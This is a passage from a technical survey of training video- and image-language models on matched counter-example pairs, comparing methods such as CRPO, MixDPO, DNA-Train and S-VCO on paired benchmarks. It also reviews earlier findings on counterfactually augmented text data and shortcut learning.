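CRPO makes the second clip by mirroring the original or playing it backwards. Before training, DeepSeek-R1, a language model, predicts from each question and its answer, without the video, whether either alteration would change the answer. The model being trained should then change or keep its answer accordingly, as with the mirrored clip of a red car. DeepSeek-R1's predictions matched human labels for 188 of 200 questions.

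The model writes eight answers to each clip. For the original, c is 1 if an answer is correct. For the altered clip, b is 1 if an answer differs from the original correct answer when it should change, or matches it when it should stay the same. With c̄ and b̄ as the group averages, and again leaving format aside, the rewards are:

Original clip: c + 0.3 × c × b̄

Altered clip: 0.5 × (b + 0.3 × b × c̄)

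The second term in each line makes success on one clip worth more when the model also does well on the other. Du and colleagues add "None of the above" to multiple-choice questions during training, because the correct answer to the altered clip may not be among the original options.

They compared CRPO with GRPO and with two methods that use altered clips only to adjust the rewards for answers about the original clip. T-GRPO adds a bonus to correct answers if the model does at least as well with frames in order as with shuffled ones. ArrowRL penalises answers that match the model's answer for the reversed clip. The table gives paired accuracy on DyBench and the share of *TimeBlind* items with all four answers correct, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

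| Training | DyBench, 4B | DyBench, 8B | *TimeBlind*, 4B | *TimeBlind*, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 50.4 | 26.5 | 27.8 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| T-GRPO | 49.8 | 54.5 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| ArrowRL | 47.5 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| CRPO | 54.8 | 58.1 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

CRPO did best in every column. It generates twice as many answers per question as GRPO, but that doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO with twice as many answers reached only 50.2% on DyBench with the 4B model.

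Du and colleagues point out a flaw in rewards such as T-GRPO's. If every correct answer in a group receives the same bonus C, the rewards' differences and standard deviation both grow by a factor of 1 + C. This factor cancels when the advantages are computed, so they stay almost the same, and T-GRPO should perform about as well as GRPO. It scored 1.6 and 2.1 points higher on DyBench, and these gaps may roughly show how much results vary by chance. CRPO's lead over GRPO is about three times as large.

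CRPO's own bonus is also the same for every successful answer in a group. It still has an effect because Du and colleagues divide the rewards for both clips by one shared standard deviation. The bonus can change the relative weight of the two clips by at most 30%. Removing it lowered the 4B model's DyBench score from 54.8% to 51.2%, a surprisingly large drop for such a small adjustment. When they kept the bonus but stopped training on the answers to altered clips, the score fell to 48.8%, close to GRPO's. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training directly on both clips.

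The reward counts any different answer as a success when the answer should change, so a model could earn it by noticing that a clip runs backwards and choosing another option at random. The results on event order are evidence against this being the main explanation for the gains. CRPO never reordered segments in training, yet the 8B model's paired accuracy on event-order questions rose from 59.7% to 70.5%, compared with 66.3% after GRPO.

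On direction of movement, however, the 8B model reached only 19.8%, up from 18.2%. Only 6.4% of the training questions have answers that mirroring would change, so the model had few opportunities to learn direction.

### More than two versions of a clip

In *Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to four versions of each clip, always including the original and one that hides the evidence. For a question about an event or a number of objects, the other two are a version that hides something irrelevant and one that removes the decisive segment. For a question about order or direction, they are a reversed version and a shuffled one.

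The model answers each version once. Besides checking each answer, the reward compares it with the answer to the original. The model should keep its answer when only something irrelevant disappears, change it when the decisive event changes, and decline to answer when the evidence is gone. The advantage of each altered version is its reward minus the original's:

A(version) = r(version) − r(original)

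This avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones, but a mediocre answer to an altered version can receive a positive advantage if the model does badly on the original. If the model does equally well on all four versions, every advantage is zero.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several methods, all using four answers per question. Average accuracy on TempCompass, MVBench and NExT-QA was 62.7% with GRPO and 64.5% when several versions were scored together. Subtracting the original's reward raised the average to 65.8%, and choosing versions to suit the question raised it to 67.4%. This last gain is further evidence that an alteration has to fit the question.

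The model also became better at declining to answer when the evidence was missing. Its F1 score, which combines how often it was right to decline with how many of the unanswerable cases it caught, rose from 0.47 to 0.67. Some of that gain was expected, because GRPO had no comparable reward for declining. The higher accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is stronger evidence that the model learned more than how to respond to hidden or missing footage.

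## What training on pairs has achieved

A model that has learned to use the clip should answer correctly on pairs it wasn't trained on, including pairs that another group made. Paired tests have become more common since 2025, and even strong models still do badly on most of them.

### Scores on paired tests

*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) lists Minimal Video Pairs among the benchmarks for models of the physical world. Two other tests use generated and simulated clips.

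Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, used a pipeline called PairFlow to generate VidPair-Halluc, a test of 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos. GPT-4.1 writes a three-sentence story with the action left blank, so that, for example, a woman chooses a dress in one version and folds it in the other. An image generator, an image editor and the video generator Wan then turn each version into three five-second clips, each starting from the last frame of the one before. People check the stories, clips and questions. When only an object or an action changes, the opening frames of the paired clips have a DINOv2 similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. *VidHalluc* accepted only pairs below 0.6.

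*PhysMind* (2026) gives newer results on Physion++, a set of simulated scenes in which the model has to predict whether two objects will touch. In a matched pair, the objects are in the same places when the prediction begins, but a hidden property such as friction differs, and so does the outcome.

The table gives scores in percent. They aren't comparable between rows, because the tests have different questions and scoring rules.

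| Test | Model | Model's score | Guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Video Pairs | best open model in 2025 | 40.2 | 25 | 92.9 |
| *TimeBlind* | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 6.3 | 98.2 |
| VidPair-Halluc, yes/no questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | – | 74.3 |
| Physion++, matched pairs | GPT-5.5 | 22.4 | 22.9 | – |

On *TimeBlind*, accuracy falls as low as 32.4% for fine distinctions in how someone acts, such as forcefully or gently. VidPair-Halluc results are harder to interpret because people also lose a quarter of the marks. The score combines the share of questions answered correctly for both videos with the share of videos for which every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can lower it a lot. Some of the questions may also be unclear.

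GPT-5.5's result on Physion++ is no better than guessing. PhysMind, the system the paper introduces, scored highest at 27.1%, only about four points above guessing. The model has to work out a hidden property and then predict an event it doesn't see, which takes more than attention to the clip. One possible explanation for these low scores is that the clips mark the two objects in colour only briefly. When the researchers kept the marks visible throughout, Gemini 3 Flash improved modestly, but three other models' accuracy on single scenes changed by less than two points.

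These results don't include GPT-6 Astra. It scored high on the hardest questions collected by Song and colleagues, which suggests that the strongest systems can now do better than the table shows, although those questions aren't pairs.

A low score also doesn't prove that the decisive detail never reached the model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* examined video encoders and a video generator without any language model attached. The researchers froze each network, trained small classifiers on its output, and tested them on the Minimal Video Pairs questions about whether an event is physically plausible. Using the output of an encoder called V-JEPA, a classifier that could compare different moments judged both clips correctly in 95.0% of pairs. A classifier that took a weighted sum of the encoder's averaged output did so in 47.5%.

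The 95.0% isn't comparable with the 40.2% in the table, because the classifiers were trained on examples from the same collection and didn't have to interpret a question. They may also have learned to recognise rendering differences between possible and impossible clips. Still, the result suggests that some encoders keep much of the necessary information. If so, training on pairs would mainly have to teach the language model to use it.

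### Real clips, edited clips and both

Huang, Wen and colleagues report accuracy on real and edited clips separately, so their test set shows most clearly what ordinary scoring misses. Each question has four options, and all figures are percentages of the 600 pairs.

| Model | Real clip correct | Edited clip correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2-HD | 25.4 | 27.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.7 | 59.9 | 52.8 |
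| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.2 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8 | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 72.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 80.3 | 74.3 |

On real clips alone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 95.8%, which would suggest little room for improvement. All three Qwen models would also rank close to or above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far better on edited clips. The 72B model is about ten times as large as the 7B model but scores only 2.9 points higher on edited clips, and the 32B model does worse than the 7B one.

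For the stronger models, the last column adds little to the first two. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets both clips right in 74.3% of pairs, the rate expected if its errors on the two clips were independent (0.925 × 0.803). For these models, the gap in accuracy between real and edited clips is what matters.

VideoChat2-HD, an older open model, scored at chance when each clip was counted separately. Guessing would get both clips right in about 6% of pairs, but VideoChat2-HD did so in only 0.7%. It probably gave the same answer to both clips in nearly every pair, either because it ignored the difference between them or because it favoured one option letter.

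### Gains on tests from the same pipeline

Training on pairs produces its largest gains on in-family tests, which come from the same pipeline as the training data. Poppi and colleagues tested MixDPO on the held-out part of *CounterVid* and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on captions of real videos and with training on the answer-side preferences alone. The table gives average accuracy (%) across six question types.

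| Model | Untrained | Real captions | Answer-side only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.9 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 | 57.1 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3-9B | 53.8 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | 56.9 | – | 77.4 | 78.0 |

In *CounterVid*, answer-side preferences alone produced 73% of the full gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 90% for InternVL3-9B and 97% for InternVL3-14B. Even these preferences rank the same answers in opposite orders for different clips, so the results don't show that the pairs of clips were unnecessary.

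Poppi and colleagues never trained on video-side preferences alone, so their results don't show that these preferences are weak. When they kept the number of training pairs constant and reduced the answer-side share from 50% to 10%, average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.0 for InternVL3-9B. The two kinds of preference seem to teach the model much the same thing, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the improvement.

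More than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average gain from training came from putting a list of actions in order, where its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 43.8%. Its accuracy at describing a single action freely rose only from 55.1% to 56.3%. The untrained model already described the order of actions correctly in its own words 70.3% of the time. It apparently recognized the order in many of those videos but couldn't give it as a sequence of numbers in the required format, so part of the improvement in ordering probably came from learning how to answer this type of question.

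Accuracy on yes/no questions about order is better evidence, since the format is familiar. It rose from 57.8% to 72.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.0% to 84.7% for InternVL3-9B, which started near chance. Poppi and colleagues kept the vision encoders frozen apart from the component that passes their output to the language model, so the improvement must come from better use of information the encoders already supplied, better answering habits, or both.

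*CounterVid* consists of pairs, but these scores are based on single answers, so they don't show how often a trained model gets both clips of a pair right.

DNA-Train raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's paired score on the 600 test pairs from 52.8% to 76.8%. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this a relative improvement of 24.0%, but it is 24 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms. Most of the gain comes from edited clips, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.1%. Accuracy on real clips rose from 91.7% to 95.8%. Averaged over single clips, the gain is about 12 points, half the paired gain.

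The trained 7B model scored 2.5 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model in general. The comparison favors DNA-Train because Gemini had not trained on edited clips from this pipeline. Gemini did better on clips that reverse cause and effect, where its paired accuracy was 80.4% and DNA-Train's was 69.0%.

### What carries over to other tests

The next table compares these in-family gains with gains on tests that other groups made. All figures are percentage-point changes from the untrained model. The third column averages four hallucination tests for MixDPO but covers only EventHallusion for DNA-Train. The last column averages six scores from three general benchmarks for MixDPO and four benchmarks for DNA-Train.

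| Method and model | In-family test | Other hallucination tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixDPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +8.3 | +2.8 | +0.9 |
| MixDPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +8.4 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| MixDPO, InternVL3-9B | +20.2 | +15.5 | −0.5 |
| DNA-Train, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +24.0 | +27.8 | +2.6 |
| DNA-Train, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +9.6 | +24.8 | +1.6 |
| DNA-Train, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +10.5 | +10.8 | +1.0 |
| DNA-Train, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | +50.7 | +39.8 | +3.7 |

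The general gains are small but mostly positive, so training on narrow, artificial pairs has not made these models worse overall. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's paired accuracy rose from 16.9% to 67.6%, while its general average rose by less than four points.

InternVL3-9B's average gain of 15.5 points in the third column comes mainly from *VidHalluc*'s test of event order, where its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 88.8%. Its average gain on the other three tests was 4.2 points. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 78.5% on the ordering test without any training, so InternVL3-9B had probably been failing for some reason other than poor perception, such as the answer format.

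The EventHallusion gains are even more doubtful. Huang, Wen and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 33.5% before DNA-Train and 61.3% after it. Poppi and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 70.1%, so the two groups must have used different questions, prompts, frames or scoring. The 36.6-point gap between their baselines is larger than the 27.8-point gain from training. The improvement may be real under one set of conditions, but the training could have mostly corrected a way of answering that another prompt would have avoided.

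Video-side preferences added little on the outside tests. Across three models and four hallucination tests, training on both kinds of preference beat answer-side training alone in eight of 12 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. If each of the 11 differences were a coin toss, a result at least this good would occur about 11% of the time. Two gains stand out, both on *VidHalluc*'s ordering questions, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.7 points and InternVL3-9B gained 5.3. Without that test, the average benefit was under 0.3 points. *CounterVid*'s joined clips train a model on almost exactly this ordering skill, so it isn't surprising that the skill transfers best.

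On general benchmarks, the largest changes were in TempCompass's caption matching, where a model picks the caption that fits a video. After MixDPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 76.2% to 80.2%, while InternVL3-9B fell from 76.7% to 69.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real captions, without any pairs, brought it to 79.6%. Most of InternVL3-9B's loss came with answer-side training, which had already lowered it to 70.7% and which also produced most of the in-family gain.

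Both groups left important kinds of transfer untested. Huang, Wen and colleagues chose general benchmarks with clips under 30 seconds to match their training clips, so their results provide little evidence about long videos. Poppi and colleagues tested on VideoMME, which includes long videos, but scores barely changed. Neither group reports results on Minimal Video Pairs or *TimeBlind*, where a model can gain little by changing which answer it favours.

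CRPO, Du and colleagues' method of training on mirrored and reversed clips, improved *TimeBlind* scores more than GRPO did. This is stronger evidence of transfer than either in-family result, because another group made the benchmark's clips and the scoring is strict. But the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on PriorPair remained close to chance on IntPhys2 despite large in-family gains.

### Image pairs and dependence on the image

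Wu, Sun and colleagues tested S-VCO only on benchmarks from other groups, so they report no in-family results. To check whether the gains were largest where a model needs the image most, they took LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B before S-VCO training and measured how far its score on each benchmark fell when they removed the images. The score fell only about 4% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Some of the largest drops were on MMHalBench, LLaVABench and MM-Vet, which ask for free-form answers about images.

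The table gives scores before and after S-VCO. MMHalBench runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench | 2.16 → 2.75 | 2.74 → 3.28 |
| LLaVABench | 61.2 → 69.5 | 74.5 → 85.0 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 → 34.7 | 41.0 → 44.0 |
| CVBench | 59.3 → 63.5 | 67.6 → 71.0 |
| MMVP | 56.0 → 56.0 | 69.0 → 73.0 |
| RealworldQA | 35.3 → 43.0 | 57.5 → 58.2 |
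| TextVQA | 46.4 → 49.2 | 58.6 → 60.3 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 → 67.2 | 74.8 → 73.9 |

S-VCO's gains tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image, as one would expect if it teaches a model to use images and not just to write better answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs showed the opposite trend, with losses on the benchmarks that depend most on the image.

A language model grades the free-text answers on all three image-dependent benchmarks, so changes in style, length or caution can also raise the scores. The other benchmarks have short answers that software can check, and LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B gained at most four points on any of them. MMVP is especially relevant because it consists of image pairs that CLIP can hardly tell apart, much like the training pairs. One model gained four points on it and the other gained none. To separate the effects of grading and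 image dependence, someone would have to compare free-text and multiple-choice questions that depend equally on the image.

The same experiments show how much the training data matters. Ordinary DPO on about 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback raised the average over nine measures by only 0.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and lowered it by 0.1% for LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B. DPO on Wu, Sun and colleagues' image pairs achieved more than half of S-VCO's gain for both models. Much of the benefit therefore came without a loss that compares images, as in the *CounterVid* results. The two datasets also differ in answer style, which may explain some of the gap in results.

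### The re-run of PaMi-VDPO

Poppi and colleagues also trained three of their models with PaMi-VDPO, Ding and colleagues' method of weighting several altered copies of a clip. Average accuracy on *CounterVid* rose by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.7 for InternVL3-9B but fell by 10.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the four outside hallucination tests, seven of the 12 scores rose and five fell. MixDPO did better than PaMi-VDPO on ten of the 12.

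Poppi and colleagues used a modified version of PaMi-VDPO. For each clip, the rejected alternatives were one cropped and one shuffled copy, whereas Ding and colleagues normally use another excerpt from the recording instead of a crop. The crop was a reasonable substitute because a *CounterVid* clip lasts about three seconds. In Ding and colleagues' tests, changing the combination of alterations made little difference, which suggests that this substitution is not the main reason for the poor results.

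The training questions probably matter more. If a video shows a man spilling coffee, a slightly cropped clip still shows it, and a shuffled one usually does so recognisably, so both are wrongly used as rejected examples. The weights can't fix this, because there is no better alternative to favour. For questions about the order of several actions, shuffling does make the answer false, but a jumbled video is much easier to reject than one in which two intact actions are swapped.

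MixDPO also had answer-side preferences, which PaMi-VDPO lacked in this comparison. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same answer-side preferences and vary only the rejected clips. The re-run is good evidence that cropping and shuffling are poor ways to teach a model about actions. It is weaker evidence about PaMi-VDPO with alterations that suit the question, the setup that Ding and colleagues found worked best.

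### Independent checks and larger models

The groups that developed MixDPO, DNA-Train and S-VCO reported the gains described above. The PaMi-VDPO re-run is an independent test of a related method, though by the developers of a competing method. Ding and colleagues had found a gain of 5.3 points on VideoHallucer with LLaVA-OneVision, but in the re-run scores changed by −1.9, +1.0 and −3.9 points. Different base models, training clips and questions could explain the discrepancy.

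mDPO, which prefers an image to a cropped copy, has fared better in one respect. Wang and colleagues had reported that it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalBench score from 2.19 to 2.39. Wu, Sun and colleagues, who followed the same selection of preference data, measured an increase from 2.16 to 2.39. But their wider set of benchmarks also revealed losses. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 53.2% on CVBench and from 56.0% to 50.3% on MMVP, both of which test visual detail. The hallucination score was reproducible, but the better use of images that it seemed to indicate was not general.

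Most of the evidence comes from small models. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters, and Poppi and colleagues went up to 14 billion. Only Huang, Wen and colleagues trained a much larger one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its paired accuracy rose by 10.5 points, less than half the 7B model's gain.

That difference need not mean that large models benefit less, because the 72B model had a much shorter reinforcement learning stage. In the earlier fine-tuning stage, where all sizes trained for one pass over the data, the gains were 5.9 points for the 7B model, 8.8 for the 32B and 9.4 for the 72B, which suggests that larger models learned at least as much from the same clips. Video-side preferences helped the larger model less, adding 2.0 points for InternVL3-9B and only 0.6 for InternVL3-14B, but a single training run at each size is not enough to establish a trend.

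Commercial researchers have worked on such pairs too. Seven of the ten people who wrote *CounterVid*, including Poppi, list Amazon Prime Video as an affiliation. The team trained only open models and cautions that its 14B experiment doesn't establish what would happen at frontier scale. Companies rarely describe their training data in full, so published experiments are a poor guide to whether frontier developers already train on counter-example pairs.

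## Limits of data augmentation against spurious correlations

Even correctly labelled pairs without artefacts can leave a model with shortcuts, because each pair changes only some cues. Researchers first encountered this problem in text, when they used counterfactually augmented data. They made this data by adding edited copies of existing examples to a training set, each with a different correct answer from its original.

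### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, changing no more than necessary. In the original reviews, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a negative verdict. A rewritten horror review keeps the word but has the opposite label, so across each pair the word no longer predicts the label.

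They trained BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, and a linear classifier based on word counts. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy after training on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited.

| Model | Training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
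| Word counts | half edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT | original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT | half edited | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Training on the edited reviews lowered scores by less than two points on the original test and raised them by 2.4 to 5.8 points on text from other sources, where a film's genre does not help the model.

The result did not hold for a harder task. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had also collected edits for SNLI, a large dataset of such sentence pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited examples. On MNLI, which poses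 the same task with text from other sources, the model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

On one test, the model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change any correct answers. Huang, Liu and Bowman also counted the different four-word sequences in each training set. They found 42,500 in the set with edits and 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size, because an edited copy repeats most of its original. If workers take about as long to edit a sentence as to write one, developers who pay for edits get less variety for their money.

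Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by testing whether workers edit the words that matter. Replacing the edited words in the training reviews with random ones lowered the word-count classifier's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words instead lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. Most of what the classifier learned that transfers to new sources therefore came from the edited words. Human edits also worked better than those from four automatic systems for reversing a text's sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% when trained with human edits, 80.0% with equally many original reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the automatic edits.

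This is good evidence that the workers edited words that matter, but it doesn't show that they edited all of them.

### Valid cues that no edit changes

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to cues that workers don't edit. For example, if a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence false, and so does changing "two" to "three". If workers only change the verb, "two" occurs equally often in true and false sentences, and a model learns to ignore numbers just as it learns to ignore words that really are irrelevant.

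A small linear model makes the trade-off precise. The label y is +1 or −1, and three cues predict it. Cues 1 and 2 are valid, meaning their relation to the label never changes, and cue s is spurious. Each cue is a vector equal to y times a fixed mean (μ₁, μ₂ or μₛ) plus random noise of variance 1. A cue's strength is the squared length of its mean. Cue s has strength 1, cue 1 has strength a, and cue 2 has strength 1 − a.

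Workers edit only cue 1. Their edits reverse the label and cue 1 together, while cues 2 and s stay as they were. Cues 2 and s therefore go with each label equally often in the combined data. Fitting a linear model by least squares gives these weights:

Ordinary data: (μ₁, μ₂, μₛ) / 3

Data with edits to cue 1: (μ₁, 0, 0) / (1 + a)

Best model without the spurious cue: (μ₁, μ₂, 0) / 2

The edits remove the spurious cue without anyone having to name it, but they also remove the second valid cue. We compare the two losses using the mean squared difference between each model's output and the best model's output, on test data where cue s is random. This difference is 1/6 for the model trained on ordinary data and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) for the model trained with edits.

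| Strength of the edited cue, a | Error, ordinary data | Error, with edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 |

If the spurious cue is random at test time, edits help only when they cover more than half of the valid evidence. Joshi and He put this break-even point at about 0.77, but their derivation leaves out the correlation between the two valid cues, and including it gives 0.5. If the spurious cue instead points the wrong way at test time, the ordinary model's error rises to 7/18, and edits do harm only when they cover less than 1/8 of the valid evidence. Incomplete edits are therefore more useful against a shortcut that reverses at test time than against one that merely stops being predictive.

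Experiments with RoBERTa show the same neglect. Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained the model on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. Each column gives the percentage accuracy on test pairs that differ by one type of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
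| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each type of edit helped with its own kind of test and hurt with the other three, but this harm depends on the share of edits in the training set. With 700 edits added to 6,300 ordinary examples, training on inserted words no longer hurt the negation score. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, training on replaced words improved results on all five types of test with only 683 edited examples among 9,427.

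Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Workers often make a sentence false by inserting "not" or "no". These words were already correlated with contradiction in SNLI, and the correlation was stronger in the edited data. On the test with "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data, which explains the damage that Huang, Liu and Bowman found.

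The question in a video-language model's prompt gives it a protection that these classifiers lacked. The model can learn to ignore colour in questions about order and still use colour for other questions. How well current models do this has to be tested.

### More kinds of edit

An obvious remedy is to change more cues. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes to reviews. The resulting pairs improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and in some settings they beat minimal human-written edits. This is at odds with the usual advice to make the two members of a pair as similar as possible, because a close match removes more spurious cues but also leaves more valid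 cues unchanged.

The amount of added data is a less reliable guide to whether augmentation helps. *CREST* (2023), a method that generates reviews with the opposite sentiment, improved accuracy on every outside dataset, and by more than human edits did, when the generated reviews made up 4% of the training set. The benefit had begun to shrink at 85%, but accuracy rose again when every review had a counterpart. For images, *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that adding 20,892 generated pictures with captions improved retrieval even on the original collection, whereas earlier work on text had often found losses on the original data. Removing the items that people judged to be mislabelled made little difference.

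The recent video experiments only partly support training on varied changes. Zhao and colleagues had to train on both kinds of event in PriorPair to avoid a drop in performance on either, but Zanella and colleagues got better rankings from any single kind of caption change than from all seven together. Variety seems to help when the generator can depict every kind of change, but several of the seven kinds that Zanella and colleagues used produced badly matched videos.

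### Shortcuts that cancel each other

Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues called a Whac-a-Mole dilemma in 2023. Their main test, UrbanCars, contains pictures in which both the background and a second object correlate with the label.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when this happens. The analysis concerns label-preserving edits, such as a new background behind the same bird. To cover a shortcut means to edit the training inputs until it no longer predicts the label. In a linear model with independent cues, the strength of a cue is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The model answers correctly if this margin is positive:

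margin = strength of the real evidence + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point to the right answer − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point to the wrong one

Suppose a model must distinguish stirring from lifting. The cook's hands indicate the right answer in 90% of the training clips (strength 2.2), the type of kitchen in 95% (2.9), and the apron in 80% (1.4). The table gives the margins for clips in which the hands are clearly visible.

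| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing covered | Apron covered | Kitchen covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Apron | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

When the kitchen is the only misleading cue, the model initially answers correctly because the hands and apron together outweigh it. Covering the apron removes its support and makes the answer wrong. The worst case still improves, from −2.1 to −0.7, and Alavi proves that in this model covering a shortcut can never lower the accuracy of the worst group. Covering the kitchen alone makes every answer correct, so a developer doesn't have to find every shortcut if the real evidence outweighs the remaining ones.

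The same pattern appeared in photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes that matched the species in 95% of cases, and added a watermark that matched it in 90%. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark did not match the species. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background did not match. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

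The losses grew with more shortcuts. In one test, pictures of cats and dogs carried eight artificial marks, such as a coloured border. After training that covered four of the marks, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. It did not rise in any of the 15 groups of such pictures. Learning to ignore some shortcuts therefore did not teach the model to ignore others.

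The experiments use small image classifiers with exact, artificial edits, and Alavi reports using AI tools for much of the theory and the experiments. Theory and measurement agree closely, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a large video-language model. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers (the type of network behind most current models), leaves open how strong and weak shortcuts interact.

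A good counter-example pair should suffer less from this problem than the edits above. If both clips show the same cook, kitchen and apron, the pair controls for all three. But if the pairs are loosely matched, because a search returned a clip from another kitchen or a generator invented new surroundings from a caption, they may balance the obvious shortcut and leave a weaker one in place.

Covering shortcuts also lowers accuracy on familiar data when the real evidence is poor. In an earlier version of the cat and dog test, with four marks, an ordinary model scored 99.2% on familiar pictures by relying on the marks, while the animals alone supported only about 73%. Likewise, when a video hardly shows the cook's hands, a model is more accurate if it guesses from the kitchen, as long as the kitchens stay the same.

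### Reacting to harmless changes

If every alteration in the training data changes the correct answer, a model can learn to change its answer whenever an input shows signs of alteration. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the kitchen. Even when only 90% of alterations change the correct answer, a model that always changes its answer is right on 90% of altered inputs, so training does little to make it use what was altered.

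In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, CLIP models trained on wrong captions began to reject rewordings that were still true. The video model that Zhao and colleagues trained on PriorPair may have had a similar problem, since it began to reject many possible events.

Adding label-preserving pairs is the natural fix, and it worked fairly well both for CLIP and for the models of Agarwal and colleagues. But a few such pairs are not enough, because edits that preserve the label have to be about as common as edits that change it and look much like them. Otherwise, the model can tell the two kinds apart by their style.

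The repair brings a risk of its own. If an edit that should be harmless also changes the decisive evidence, the pair trains the model to ignore that evidence. Alavi calculated how many such errors a model can tolerate. In the kitchen example, with only the kitchen covered, the hands have to remain a better guide than the apron, which is right 80% of the time. If a share δ of the edits silently reverses the action but keeps the label, the hands agree with the label in this share of the training clips:

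0.9(1 − δ) + 0.1δ = 0.9 − 0.8δ

This stays above 0.8 only while δ is below 12.5%. If the apron is covered too, the hands only have to do better than chance, and the limit on δ rises to 50%.

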